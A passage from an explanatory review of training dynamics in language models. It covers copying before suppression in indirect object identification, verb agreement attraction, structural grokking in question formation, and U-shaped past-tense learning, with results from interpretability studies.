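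Their best evidence comes from comparing two layer swaps. When they combined the final bottom and top blocks with intermediate blocks from around the start of the second phase, the mixed model copied even more than the original. When they combined the final bottom and intermediate blocks with top blocks from earlier in training, the peak in copying disappeared. Inserting the final intermediate block alone did not improve translation, so the final bottom and intermediate layers evidently work together to limit copying.

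In the logit lens results from the second phase, correct translations that share tokens with the source word lost probability in many of the upper layers and regained it only in the last two layers. Correct translations without shared tokens showed no such drop. The model seems to penalize tokens from the source word even when they belong in the answer. Such a penalty would also fit the temporary dip in accuracy on identical words early in the second phase.

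None of this shows that the penalty comes from the translation mechanism. The intermediate layers contain many components, and one of them could suppress copying without depending on those that represent meaning. To settle this, researchers would have to disable the shared representation while leaving the rest of the block intact, and see whether copying returned.

An example from the EuroLLM study suggests the same conclusion but has a similar gap in its evidence. The unmodified model copied the French word "tour" when it should have answered "tower". After Körner and colleagues inserted an averaged representation of the concept, it answered correctly. The representation of meaning may have suppressed the copying. But it replaced the model's own state at the last token of "tour", so the intervention may also have erased the information the model needed to copy the word.

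## Why do models pass through a stage of preferring the wrong name?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn to copy names from the prompt before they learn to suppress a name that has already appeared twice. Models that can only copy give a higher probability to the name that appears more often, and in this task that name is always wrong. Dahiya and Blondin tested this explanation in Pythia models of three sizes.

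### The task

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and used it to study a trained model, GPT-2 small. The indirect object, "Mary", occurs once, and the subject, "John", occurs twice. The usual score is the logit difference,

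LD = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name.

A forced choice counts as correct when LD is positive. Both logits go through the same softmax, so LD is also the log of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. At an LD of −0.753, the repeated name is about 2.1 times as probable as the correct one. The prompts vary which name comes first, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the first or the last name.

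Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average LD of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence. A third group, the name movers, copies whichever name it attends to, which is usually "Mary" because of this steering. Without it, the name movers could just as well copy "John".

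Trained models also have heads that directly suppress copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. The researchers estimate that this behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

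In GPT-2 small, such heads slightly hurt performance on the name task because they lower the prediction of "Mary", which the name movers have already made strong. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that they help in Pythia. There, both names are already strong predictions when the information reaches these heads, which lower the one that occurs more often.

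### The below-chance window

Pythia models start near 50% accuracy on the forced choice. Accuracy then falls to 31.7% in the 160-million-parameter model and 29.3% in the 410-million model, both at step 2,000, and to 36.3% in the 1-billion model at step 1,000. It later climbs to nearly 100%. Dahiya and Blondin call the stretch below 50% the below-chance window. The 160-million model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling during this window, so the model is not getting worse in general.

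The dip also appears in nine other runs of the 160-million-parameter model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. The lowest accuracy in each run ranges from 14.7% to 36.3% and averages 27.7%.

The preference for the wrong name also persists when the prompts change. With new names and new sentence templates, the original 160-million-parameter model scored 34.2% at its low point. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, it preferred the correct name only once. With full names of two tokens each, it chose correctly on 7.5% of prompts.

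Two years earlier, Tigges and colleagues had followed the same task through Pythia's training and reported that performance generally does not fall once a model begins to learn a task. This is compatible with the dip if the model begins to learn the task only when its performance recovers. Tigges and colleagues also looked for the heads that perform the task at each checkpoint, but noted that their method gives few meaningful results at early checkpoints, where performance is poor. They found that name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Step 2,000 is about 4.2 billion tokens, so the dip comes at about the time the models start to copy names.

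### What happens at the second "John"

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for where in the sentence the wrong preference arises. They replaced the model's state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence in which "Alice" gives the drink. At the 160-million model's low point, this patch made the average LD positive. In the fully trained model, it lowered the average LD from +3.790 to −0.333. So the original state at this position moves the model towards the wrong name at the low point, but towards the right one at the end of training.

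No other tested position showed such a reversal. Disrupting the first "John" raised LD by about 2 at both checkpoints, while disrupting "Mary" lowered it at both. One would expect this if the model copies names from these positions, because disrupting a name makes it harder to copy.

Since random numbers worked almost as well, the patch does not show what is harmful about the original state. One candidate is the information that the name is a repeat. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports that a simple probe could recover this information from the state with 99% accuracy during the dip. That result is less impressive given that the probe reached about 89% in a network with random weights.

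Dahiya and Blondin then removed a direction in the state that encodes the repetition. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting, whereas it should have risen if this information caused the error. Removing random directions made almost no difference. This signal, at least, does not cause the wrong preference, and may have slightly weakened it.

Another possibility is that the model gives an extra boost to a name that fills both subject positions. Let *z*₁₁ be the logit of a name when it fills both, *z*₁₀ and *z*₀₁ its logits when it fills only the first or only the second, and *z*₀₀ its logit when it fills neither. The extra boost is

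*I* = *z*₁₁ − *z*₁₀ − *z*₀₁ + *z*₀₀.

*I* was negative at the low point of every model tested, including −1.05 in the 160-million model. Two mentions therefore raise a name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. But two mentions can still raise it more than one does, which is enough to produce the error. Suppose one mention raises a name's logit by 2.0 and two mentions raise it by 3.2. Then *I* is −0.8, but the logit for "John" still rises more than the logit for "Mary", by 3.2 compared with 2.0.

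### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find the heads responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each attention head in turn and selected those whose replacement shifted the model toward the correct name. This gave 21 of 144 heads in the 160-million-parameter model, 17 of 384 in the 410-million-parameter model and 22 of 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model. They then measured the effects of these same heads on separate prompts.

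In the first test, they replaced each selected head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over sentences in which no name is repeated. This removes what the head contributes on a particular prompt. The average covers many names, so it avoids introducing one particular rival name, as a state from the "Alice" sentence might. At the low points, the replacement raised LD by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest.

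LD can rise simply because "John" becomes less probable, even if an unrelated name overtakes "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin therefore also compared "Mary" with whichever was more probable, "John" or an unrelated name. The average effect was positive in all three models, but in the 1-billion model it could not be distinguished from zero after they accounted for shared sentence templates.

They also tested whether replacing similar heads would work as well. For the 160-million-parameter model, they built 200 comparison sets of heads from the same layers that also attended to the names and had similar effects on the output. Replacing the selected heads raised LD by 1.09 on these prompts, while no comparison set raised it by more than 0.06. But in the separately trained model of the same size with more frequent checkpoints, the selected heads raised LD by 0.319 and the best comparison set raised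 it by 0.316. The evidence that the selected heads are special is strong in the first run but much weaker in the second.

Dahiya and Blondin next tested whether these heads copy names. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced the information that the selected heads took from the first "John" with what the heads would have taken if the other name had stood there. In the 160-million model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3. The logits moved in the same directions in the other models, though only about a fifth as far in the 1-billion model. If the heads merely raised the logit of whichever name occurs twice, this replacement should not have lowered the original name's logit and raised the other's.

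This kind of copying is often useful because, as McDougall and colleagues suggest, most English words become more likely once a text has used them. The name task is an exception because the name that appears most often is the wrong answer.

Some of these heads may later contribute to correct answers. Dahiya and Blondin list head 6 in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model among the harmful ones. Tigges and colleagues list a name mover head with the same number and found that it took on this role after about 4 billion tokens, close to the model's low point.

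If both papers number the heads the same way, the two findings are consistent. A head that copies names can help or harm depending on which name it attends to, and at step 2,000 little steers it towards the correct one. Dahiya and Blondin also report that in this model, the harmful heads as a group eventually became helpful.

### How suppression arrives

In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that most weakened the preference for the correct name when they replaced its output with its average. In the 160-million model, replacing this head lowered LD from 3.79 to 1.13. They then traced the head back through earlier checkpoints. The table shows how much attention the head gives from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and how strongly its output directly raises or lowers the logit of "John".

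| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct push on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head's attention to the repeated name jumped from under 1% to 85% within 1,000 steps, as accuracy began to recover. The head's direct effect on the logit kept growing for much longer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the corresponding head's attention rose from 6% to 72% over the same interval.

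To test whether this change could cause the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's mature weights into each model at its low point. The average LD became positive in all three models. The transplant closed 35% of the gap to the final LD in the 160-million-parameter model, 68% in the 410-million and 41% in the 1-billion. Accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81%, respectively. Transplanting eight other heads together never closed more than 11% of the gap.

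Strengthening the early head did not have the same effect. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16 in the 160-million model, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the head has to learn a different computation. The transplanted head has to work with what the early network provides, so the transplant also suggests that the rest of that network already supplies much of the information a mature suppressing head needs.

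Suppression accounts for only part of the fully trained models' ability to choose the correct name. Without its main suppressing head, the fully trained 160-million-parameter model still chose the correct name on 78% of prompts, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so on 99%. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the fully trained weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%.

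It is less clear what starts the recovery. In the separately trained model with more frequent checkpoints, the copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and a group of heads that suppress the repeated name in the mature model became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. This order fits the explanation. But if accuracy had already recovered well before step 6,000, those heads may have strengthened a recovery that something else began.

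Tracing mature heads back through training can also miss heads that did the same job earlier and then stopped. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found such turnover among induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In three models with about 1 billion parameters, the heads responsible for this ability when it formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Dahiya and Blondin's results would miss an early suppressing head that later faded, although the low accuracy suggests no such head was very effective during the dip.

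McDougall and colleagues speculated in 2023 that suppressing heads form to restrain naive copying early in training. They proposed looking at saved checkpoints to see whether the heads and the copying develop at the same time. In the Pythia models, strong suppression comes after harmful copying, which fits the idea that suppression develops in response.

They also considered a rival theory, that these heads keep the model from becoming overconfident. That seems a poor explanation for sentences like these, because the 160-million model gives the repeated name a probability of only about 2.4% at its low point. However, a head learns from all the training text, so these sentences alone cannot rule out the theory.

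### Other models and other tasks

Larger Pythia models go through a similar stage. At step 2,000, accuracy was 32.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 42.0% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Replacing the state at the second mention of the repeated name at that step raised LD by 0.84 in the smaller model and 0.43 in the larger one. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered LD by about 4 in both models.

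Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 models that researchers at Stanford had trained independently. At step 1,500, both preferred the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first feedforward block with output from a sentence without a repeated name raised LD by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, both replacements lowered LD considerably. The order of development recurred, although a different head suppressed the repeated name in each model. The timing of recovery also varied, and the same ability can appear at different times in different runs by chance.

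The early result for OLMo is weaker. At the one early checkpoint tested, the 1-billion-parameter model chose correctly on 43.7% of prompts and had an average LD of −0.220. Replacing the state at the second mention raised LD by only 0.045, about a fifth of the increase needed to reach zero. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered LD by 5.1.

These checks show that, in several kinds of model, information about the repeated name can be harmful early in training. They do not show that copying heads cause the harm in all of them, because Dahiya and Blondin tested those heads only in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

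A related reversal occurs in the Greater-Than task, where a model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. The score for this sentence is

score = total probability of 24 to 99 − total probability of 00 to 23.

A model that copied "23" would therefore get the answer wrong. At step 1,000, the 160-million model had a positive score on 32.0% of prompts, the 410-million model on 55.3% and the 1-billion model on 26.7%.

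Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at "23" with the state from a sentence with a different starting year. At step 1,000, this raised the three models' average scores by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.32. At the end of training, it lowered each model's average by about 0.7, which is unsurprising because a model needs the correct starting year to solve the task. The early improvement means that the information about the year was lowering the scores at that stage, even in the 410-million model, which was already above chance. The experiment did not test whether copying caused this.

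In another test, the prompt gave the capitals of two countries and then asked for the first capital again. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 and ended at 91.7%. In the mature model, a head lowers the competing answer, but that head had almost no effect during the dip.

Not every task goes through a reversal. In subject–verb agreement, replacing the state at a distracting noun between the subject and verb had a small positive effect throughout training, 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end.

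### How often does the wrong name appear in the output?

At its low point, the 160-million-parameter model hardly ever wrote either name under greedy decoding. The repeated name had an average rank of 14.9 among all tokens, and the correct name had an average rank of 29.4. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the median ranks were 57 for the repeated name and 98 for the correct name.

Copying the repeated name is therefore not the main type of error at this checkpoint, at least in the model's free answers. The preference that reverses is between two fairly improbable words. In translation, by contrast, Körner and colleagues found an initial phase dominated by copying.

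The preference is still real. It appears across training runs and prompts, and changing particular parts of the network changes it in predictable ways.

### Why does copying come first?

Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that they do not explain why models develop copying before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

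Their experiments with small models show that the data can produce such a stage. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols with two rules:

*x*, *y*, *z* → *z*

*a*, *b*, *a* → *b*

The first rule applied to between 90% and 98% of the sequences, so copying the last symbol was usually right, but it was always wrong on the rest. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rarer sequences fell below chance at some point. In nine of them, replacing the repeated symbol helped at first and did harm later. A common copying rule with a rare exception is enough to create the pattern, but this does not show that the same imbalance causes it in ordinary text.

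In another experiment, they mixed sentences from the name task into Wikipedia text and tested the models on names that had not appeared in those sentences. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy fell below 50% and then recovered to about 90%. At 30%, there was no such dip, but final accuracy was only 75.7%. Without any added sentences, the model never learned the task and ended at 28.3%. Models can therefore learn the task without first falling below chance, and whether they fall depends on how often they see examples.

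Two other small models were trained only on ordinary web text. Their accuracy stayed close to 50%, but their average LD was negative for long stretches of training. Replacing the state at the repeated name raised LD at 64 of 65 checkpoints in one model and at all 46 in the other. Training on ordinary text was enough to make the repeated name lower LD, but neither model developed a strong preference for the correct name, even though one was trained for 200,000 steps.

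## Which grammatical errors come first, and what replaces them?

When language models choose between two forms of an English verb, they first favour the form that is more common overall, then the form that matches the nearest noun, and later, increasingly, the form that matches the subject. Michaelov and Arnett found this order in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The two early kinds of error are easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell what replaces them, because a model can get more verbs right either by learning a rule of grammar or by using longer stretches of context.

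### Agreement attraction

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the athlete knows" and "the athletes know". In "The athletes near the bike know", the singular noun "bike" comes between the plural subject and its verb. People sometimes use "knows" in such sentences, an error linguists call agreement attraction.

Michaelov and Arnett took sentences of this kind from a public collection of language model tests and from a 1992 experiment on people. They made the models choose between the singular and plural forms of 16 verbs, and scored each combination of subject and intervening noun separately. The table shows how often a model would choose correctly between "is" and "are" if it followed a single strategy.

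| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Choose the commoner form | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | is | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The athletes near the bike | are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If a model switched completely from using the more common verb form to matching the verb to the nearest noun, its average accuracy would stay at 50%, but its answers would reverse in two of the four conditions. After "The athletes near the bike", it would answer "is" both before and after the switch, so this condition alone could not show that the reason for the error had changed.

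The real models came close to this pattern. At first they rated "is" above "are" almost regardless of the subject. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times in their training text and "are" about 816 million times. For the other 15 verbs, the plural form is more frequent, partly because it also appears in phrases such as "to know". For example, "know" occurs 131 million times and "knows" 11 million times. The models initially favoured the plural of these verbs, so a general preference for singular verbs cannot explain the early errors. The preference for the plural was much weaker for "stimulate", which is only about twice as frequent as "stimulates", the smallest ratio among the 15.

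Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy on "are" rose sharply when the noun beside the verb was plural. It did not rise when that noun was singular, as in "The athletes near the bike", and accuracy on "is" fell sharply after "The athlete near the bikes". The other verbs showed the same pattern with singular and plural swapped. Accuracy then improved in all conditions until the end of training. The average across conditions hardly improved before steps 256 to 512, so it hid much of the change.

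The order was clearer in some cases than in others. The smaller models were less stable, the runs differed somewhat, and for some verbs, such as "observe", the preference for one form briefly flipped at step 512. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not predicted these phases.

### Why some verbs follow later

Some singular verbs, such as "admires", are split into two tokens. These verbs went through the same stages later than single-token verbs such as "knows", and the model's accuracy on them fell less in the condition where the nearest noun is misleading. Michaelov and Arnett offer a possible explanation, which they did not test separately. Models generally learn word pairs before longer sequences, and getting the number of a split verb right depends on a longer sequence. If "admires" is split into "adm" and "ires", the model has to make "ires"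 more probable after "athlete adm" than after "athletes adm", so the noun is two tokens back instead of one, as it is for "knows".

The result for these verbs also depends on the scoring. When Michaelov and Arnett divided each log-probability by the number of tokens, the singular form scored higher at every checkpoint after early training, whatever the subject. They consider this correction too strong. Single-token verbs provide better evidence because the correction doesn't change their scores.

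### Attraction in fully trained models

The nearest noun, or at least one between the subject and the verb, still influences fully trained models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed". It compared the surprisal of the verb with the time people take to read it.

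After a singular subject and a singular intervening noun, "were" was on average 7.2 bits more surprising than "was", or about 150 times less probable. When the intervening noun was plural ("posters"), the gap shrank to about 4.9 bits, or a factor of 30. The model would still nearly always pass a forced-choice test between the two verbs, even though the plural noun had made "were" about five times as probable.

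This effect is probably not just left over from the early stage. The word directly before the verb is "unsurprisingly", so word pairs cannot produce the effect. It was also much weaker after plural subjects, whereas matching the verb to the nearest noun should produce an equally strong effect after singular and plural subjects. People show a similar asymmetry. In sentences with relative clauses, however, results differed between models, and none reproduced the human pattern.

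### What changes inside the models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for internal features that help models choose the right verb. They used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal states of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the correct choice at each checkpoint.

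In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on agreement tests rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Many of the important early features responded to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". A feature for prepositions had almost no effect until the last of the three checkpoints compared, at 286 billion tokens, which accounted for 99% of its total estimated effect. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

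A model that recognises prepositions could work out that "bike" in "near the bike" is not the subject. Bayazit and colleagues do not show that the model uses its preposition feature this way. They labelled the features by hand and estimated most of the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature. A feature for plural nouns would also be useful whether a model matches the verb to the nearest noun or to the subject. The results are good evidence that the model's categories become more general, but they do not show how the model combines those categories.

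### Two rules for forming a question

Ordinary text contains too many overlapping clues to show which rule a model has learned, so researchers also train small models on artificial English. In a common task, question formation, the model must turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

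Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands, and is the correct one in English. They disagree on the sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- linear rule: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- hierarchical rule: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All the training questions fit both rules, but the test sentences fit only the hierarchical one. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. The usual score is based only on the first word of the question, so guessing among the four auxiliaries gives 25%.

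### Structural grokking

Several early studies concluded that ordinary transformers do not learn the hierarchical rule in this test. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this largely to ending training too soon. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving, while Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps. On tasks where earlier work had reported accuracies below 20%, their average accuracy across runs reached 80%, and several runs came close to 100%.

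They named this delayed improvement structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the models could already handle new sentences of familiar kinds and only later succeeded on sentences with a different structure. Medium-depth transformers succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

What a model is trained to predict matters, as well as how long it trains. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained to predict every word, including those of the original statement, with models trained only to produce the answer. After 300,000 steps, the models that predicted every word averaged 76% on question formation. None of the alternatives averaged more than 60%, even when the researchers varied the size and shape of the networks. Some of the earlier studies had trained their models only to produce the answer.

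A similar delay occurs outside English. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small models to judge strings of brackets. The models could settle fairly early on the rule that opening and closing brackets must be equal in number. Those that settled on the stricter rule, that the brackets must also nest properly, often did so long after mastering the familiar examples.

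### Which data favour which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that the choice of rule depends heavily on the statements in the training data. In this task, models also learn to copy statements unchanged, and these do not have to fit both rules. The researchers kept the questions the same, varied the statements, and trained 50 models with different random seeds on each dataset.

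The study compared two kinds of statement. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", it interrupts the main clause. None of the 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, but most models did when all the statements were centre-embedded.

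Qin and colleagues explain this by what the model needs to predict the next word. In "the dogs that do wait", the verb is close to its subject, so a short sequence of words is enough to predict its form. In "My unicorn that the dogs do see does move", the model has to connect "does" with "unicorn" across a clause with its own subject and verb. Tracking clauses helps with such sentences, and the model can then apply the same ability to questions.

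Very small changes in the data had large effects. When 99% of the statements were right-branching and 1% centre-embedded, the models consistently scored 0%, as the linear rule predicts. Without that 1%, the score rose to about 25%, the level of guessing, so right-branching statements alone had not taught the models to apply the linear rule to the test sentences. They apparently needed to see a few centre-embedded sentences before they could apply any rule to them. Conversely, adding 1% of right-branching statements to centre-embedded ones made the models much less likely to follow the hierarchical rule.

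The same researchers found a related pattern in a task closer to agreement attraction. Models had to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, where the correct verb is "smiles" but the nearest noun, "peacocks", would take "smile". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on sentences like the zebra example. As that share rose to 50%, most models came to choose the verb that agrees with the subject, both in these sentences and in centre-embedded ones.

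Models trained on natural text can also end up with the linear rule. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that models trained on 10 million words from recordings of speech to children tended to follow it when forming questions. Architecture also affects which rule a model favours. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), transformers with an added stack, a form of memory suited to nested structures, favoured the hierarchical rule much more strongly than standard transformers, though not equally on every task.

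### Why some runs swing between rules

In every run that Qin and colleagues plotted on the original dataset, which mixes both kinds of statement, accuracy on the test sentences fell to 0% soon after the training loss levelled off. At that point the models followed the linear rule. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely from one checkpoint to the next, while accuracy on familiar kinds of question remained stable.

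The researchers measured these swings by total variation, the average change in accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints:

TV = (1 / *T*) × sum over checkpoints of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|,

where *T* is the number of checkpoints. They saved one every 2,000 steps, or about 150 per run. A run that rose once from 0% to 100% and stayed there would have a TV of about 0.007. A run that jumped back and forth between 20% and 70% would have a TV of 0.5.

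In question formation, every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statements, while the unstable runs ended in between. Runs were most often unstable when the data contained substantial amounts of both kinds of statement. Qin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds favour different rules. Either rule answers all the questions correctly, so a small change in the weights can presumably change which rule the model applies to the test sentences without affecting the loss on the questions.

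Variety in the data matters too. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed but varied the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had been trained on or similar ones. With about 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, most runs settled on the hierarchical rule for all the test sentences.

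Averaging over runs can hide these differences, just as averaging over conditions does. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports results from 80 question-formation models per setting. When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy and seldom applied either rule consistently, while most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%. Some runs still learned the linear rule when all the statements were centre-embedded, so the data affect how likely a model is to learn each rule but don't fully determine which one it learns.

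### Does a rule replace the heuristic?

In question formation, the linear rule remains in the network after the model's behaviour switches to the other rule. Ahuja and colleagues searched trained models for subnetworks, sets of attention heads that follow one rule when the other heads are switched off. In one search they looked for sets that answered the test sentences correctly, and in another for sets that answered the training questions correctly but the test sentences wrongly.

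At step 15,000, a complete model with 48 heads scored 30% on the test sentences. One subset of its heads scored 100%, and another scored 0% while still answering familiar questions perfectly. A subnetwork for the linear rule became detectable around step 6,000, and one for the hierarchical rule around step 9,000, when the complete model still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training, even as the complete model increasingly followed the hierarchical rule.

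A search like this might create the behaviour it is meant to find, as might the search for bigram subnetworks, but the controls here are stronger. The same method found neither rule in networks with random weights. After Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork with any of the 128 search settings they tried. But models with a single head per layer contained neither subnetwork on average and still scored about 70%, so a model can reach a good score without two separable sets of heads.

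Even a perfect test score does not prove that a model represents the structure of a sentence. A model could move the second auxiliary if "who" or "that" comes before the first one, and otherwise move the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for all the sentence types described above without any concept of a main clause. It would fail on a subject with two relative clauses, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing and who does wait does move". Measurements by Murty and colleagues count somewhat against such shortcuts. The researchers estimated how well a network that combines words into nested phrases could imitate each transformer, and the match was best at the depth where models most often succeeded. But this is a correlation across a few model sizes, and models that failed the test also developed roughly correct phrase structures.

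The case that ordinary language models learn a rule is weaker still. In "athletes near the bike know", the verb is the fifth word, so a model that used only the four preceding words could take the subject into account. Michaelov and Arnett point out that simple 5-gram models score well above chance on several standard grammar tests, but they leave the cause of the later gains open. A model could also learn a looser pattern than an exact word sequence, such as a plural noun, a preposition, "the", another noun and then a plural verb.

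In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how far such knowledge depends on particular words. They removed from English Wikipedia text the sentences that distinguish the two rules for agreement, including those with a noun between subject and verb. Small models trained only on the remaining text scored 56.0% on an agreement test. Models scored 61.5% if half of the sentences in a first stage of training were of the removed kind and the second stage had none. This gain of 5.5 percentage points shrank to 0.8 when the researchers gave every English token a new code for the second stage.

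A fully abstract rule should have helped more with the recoded text, since its grammar was identical. But the models were small, and Yamaguchi and colleagues froze all the transformer layers during the second stage, which may have made any rule hard to reuse. A score near 50% is also ambiguous, because a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score exactly 50% on a test that balances singular and plural subjects and intervening nouns.

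Sentences with a longer gap between subject and verb would be more informative, such as "The athletes near the bike behind the old stone wall know". A model that relies on a fixed stretch of context should start to make errors when the subject falls outside it, while a model that has learned the rule should not. Michaelov and Arnett tested only short prepositional phrases, so we cannot tell from their results when, or whether, the Pythia models learn the rule.

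## Can a model lose an ability, or acquire a new error late?

A model can lose an ability or acquire a new error late in training, but a falling score alone is not enough to show either. The early score may have come from a bias that suited the test rather than from an ability, and it is not possible to tell from the later score which errors became more common.

### The past tense debate

Children learning English often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and eventually go back to "went". Linguists call the middle stage overregularisation, because the child adds the regular "-ed" ending to a verb that doesn't take it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) puts such errors at 5% to 10% of children's productions, so the dip in accuracy is usually modest.

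In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn verb stems into past tenses and reported the same U-shaped course. The network had no explicit rule for "-ed" and no separate store of exceptions, which suggested that children might not need them either. Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a rebuttal arguing that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, and that the network's U-shape came from its training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had trained it on irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones, whereas the mix of verbs that children hear stays constant.

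Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network ranked the right form highest for only about 67% of verbs. It made some mistakes that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate" or "pang" as the past tense of "ping".

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) repeated the experiment with a pair of LSTMs, one to process the stem and one to produce the past tense. Their data contained 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and the mix stayed the same throughout training. The network learned nearly all the verbs it trained on and got about 99% of new regular verbs right. When it failed on a new irregular verb, it always overregularised, as in "throwed".

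Irregular verbs as a group showed no clear U-shape, but individual verbs alternated between correct and incorrect forms. The network's past tense of "cling" was "clinged" after 5 passes through the data, "clung" after 11, "cling" after 13, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18. It got the verb wrong at least once more before settling on "clung". Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman had described such oscillations in 1991 and called them a micro U-shape.

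These outputs show that the type of error changed, at least for individual verbs, since "cling" and "clinged" are different mistakes. But overregularisation did not cause every relapse. "Catch" alternated between "caught" and the unchanged "catch", and never became "catched" at any of the points Kirov and Cotterell list. For the verbs as a whole, they plotted accuracy over training but not the share of each type of error, so the most common type at each stage is unknown.

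### A curve with an exception

Real verbs differ in frequency and sound, which makes it hard to tell why one relapses and another does not. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, replaced them with a curve. A small network received a number *x* between 0 and 1 and had to output

sin(2π*x*) + 0.8 if *x* is between 0.55 and 0.70,

sin(2π*x*) otherwise.

The sine plays the part of the regular pattern and the raised stretch that of the irregular verbs. About 15% of the training points lay in the raised stretch, and the mix never changed. This is a regression task and not a language model, so the network outputs a number and cannot make distinct types of error. But one can measure whether its wrong answers move towards the regular pattern. The offset at time *t* is

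Δₜ = average of [network's output − sin(2π*x*)],

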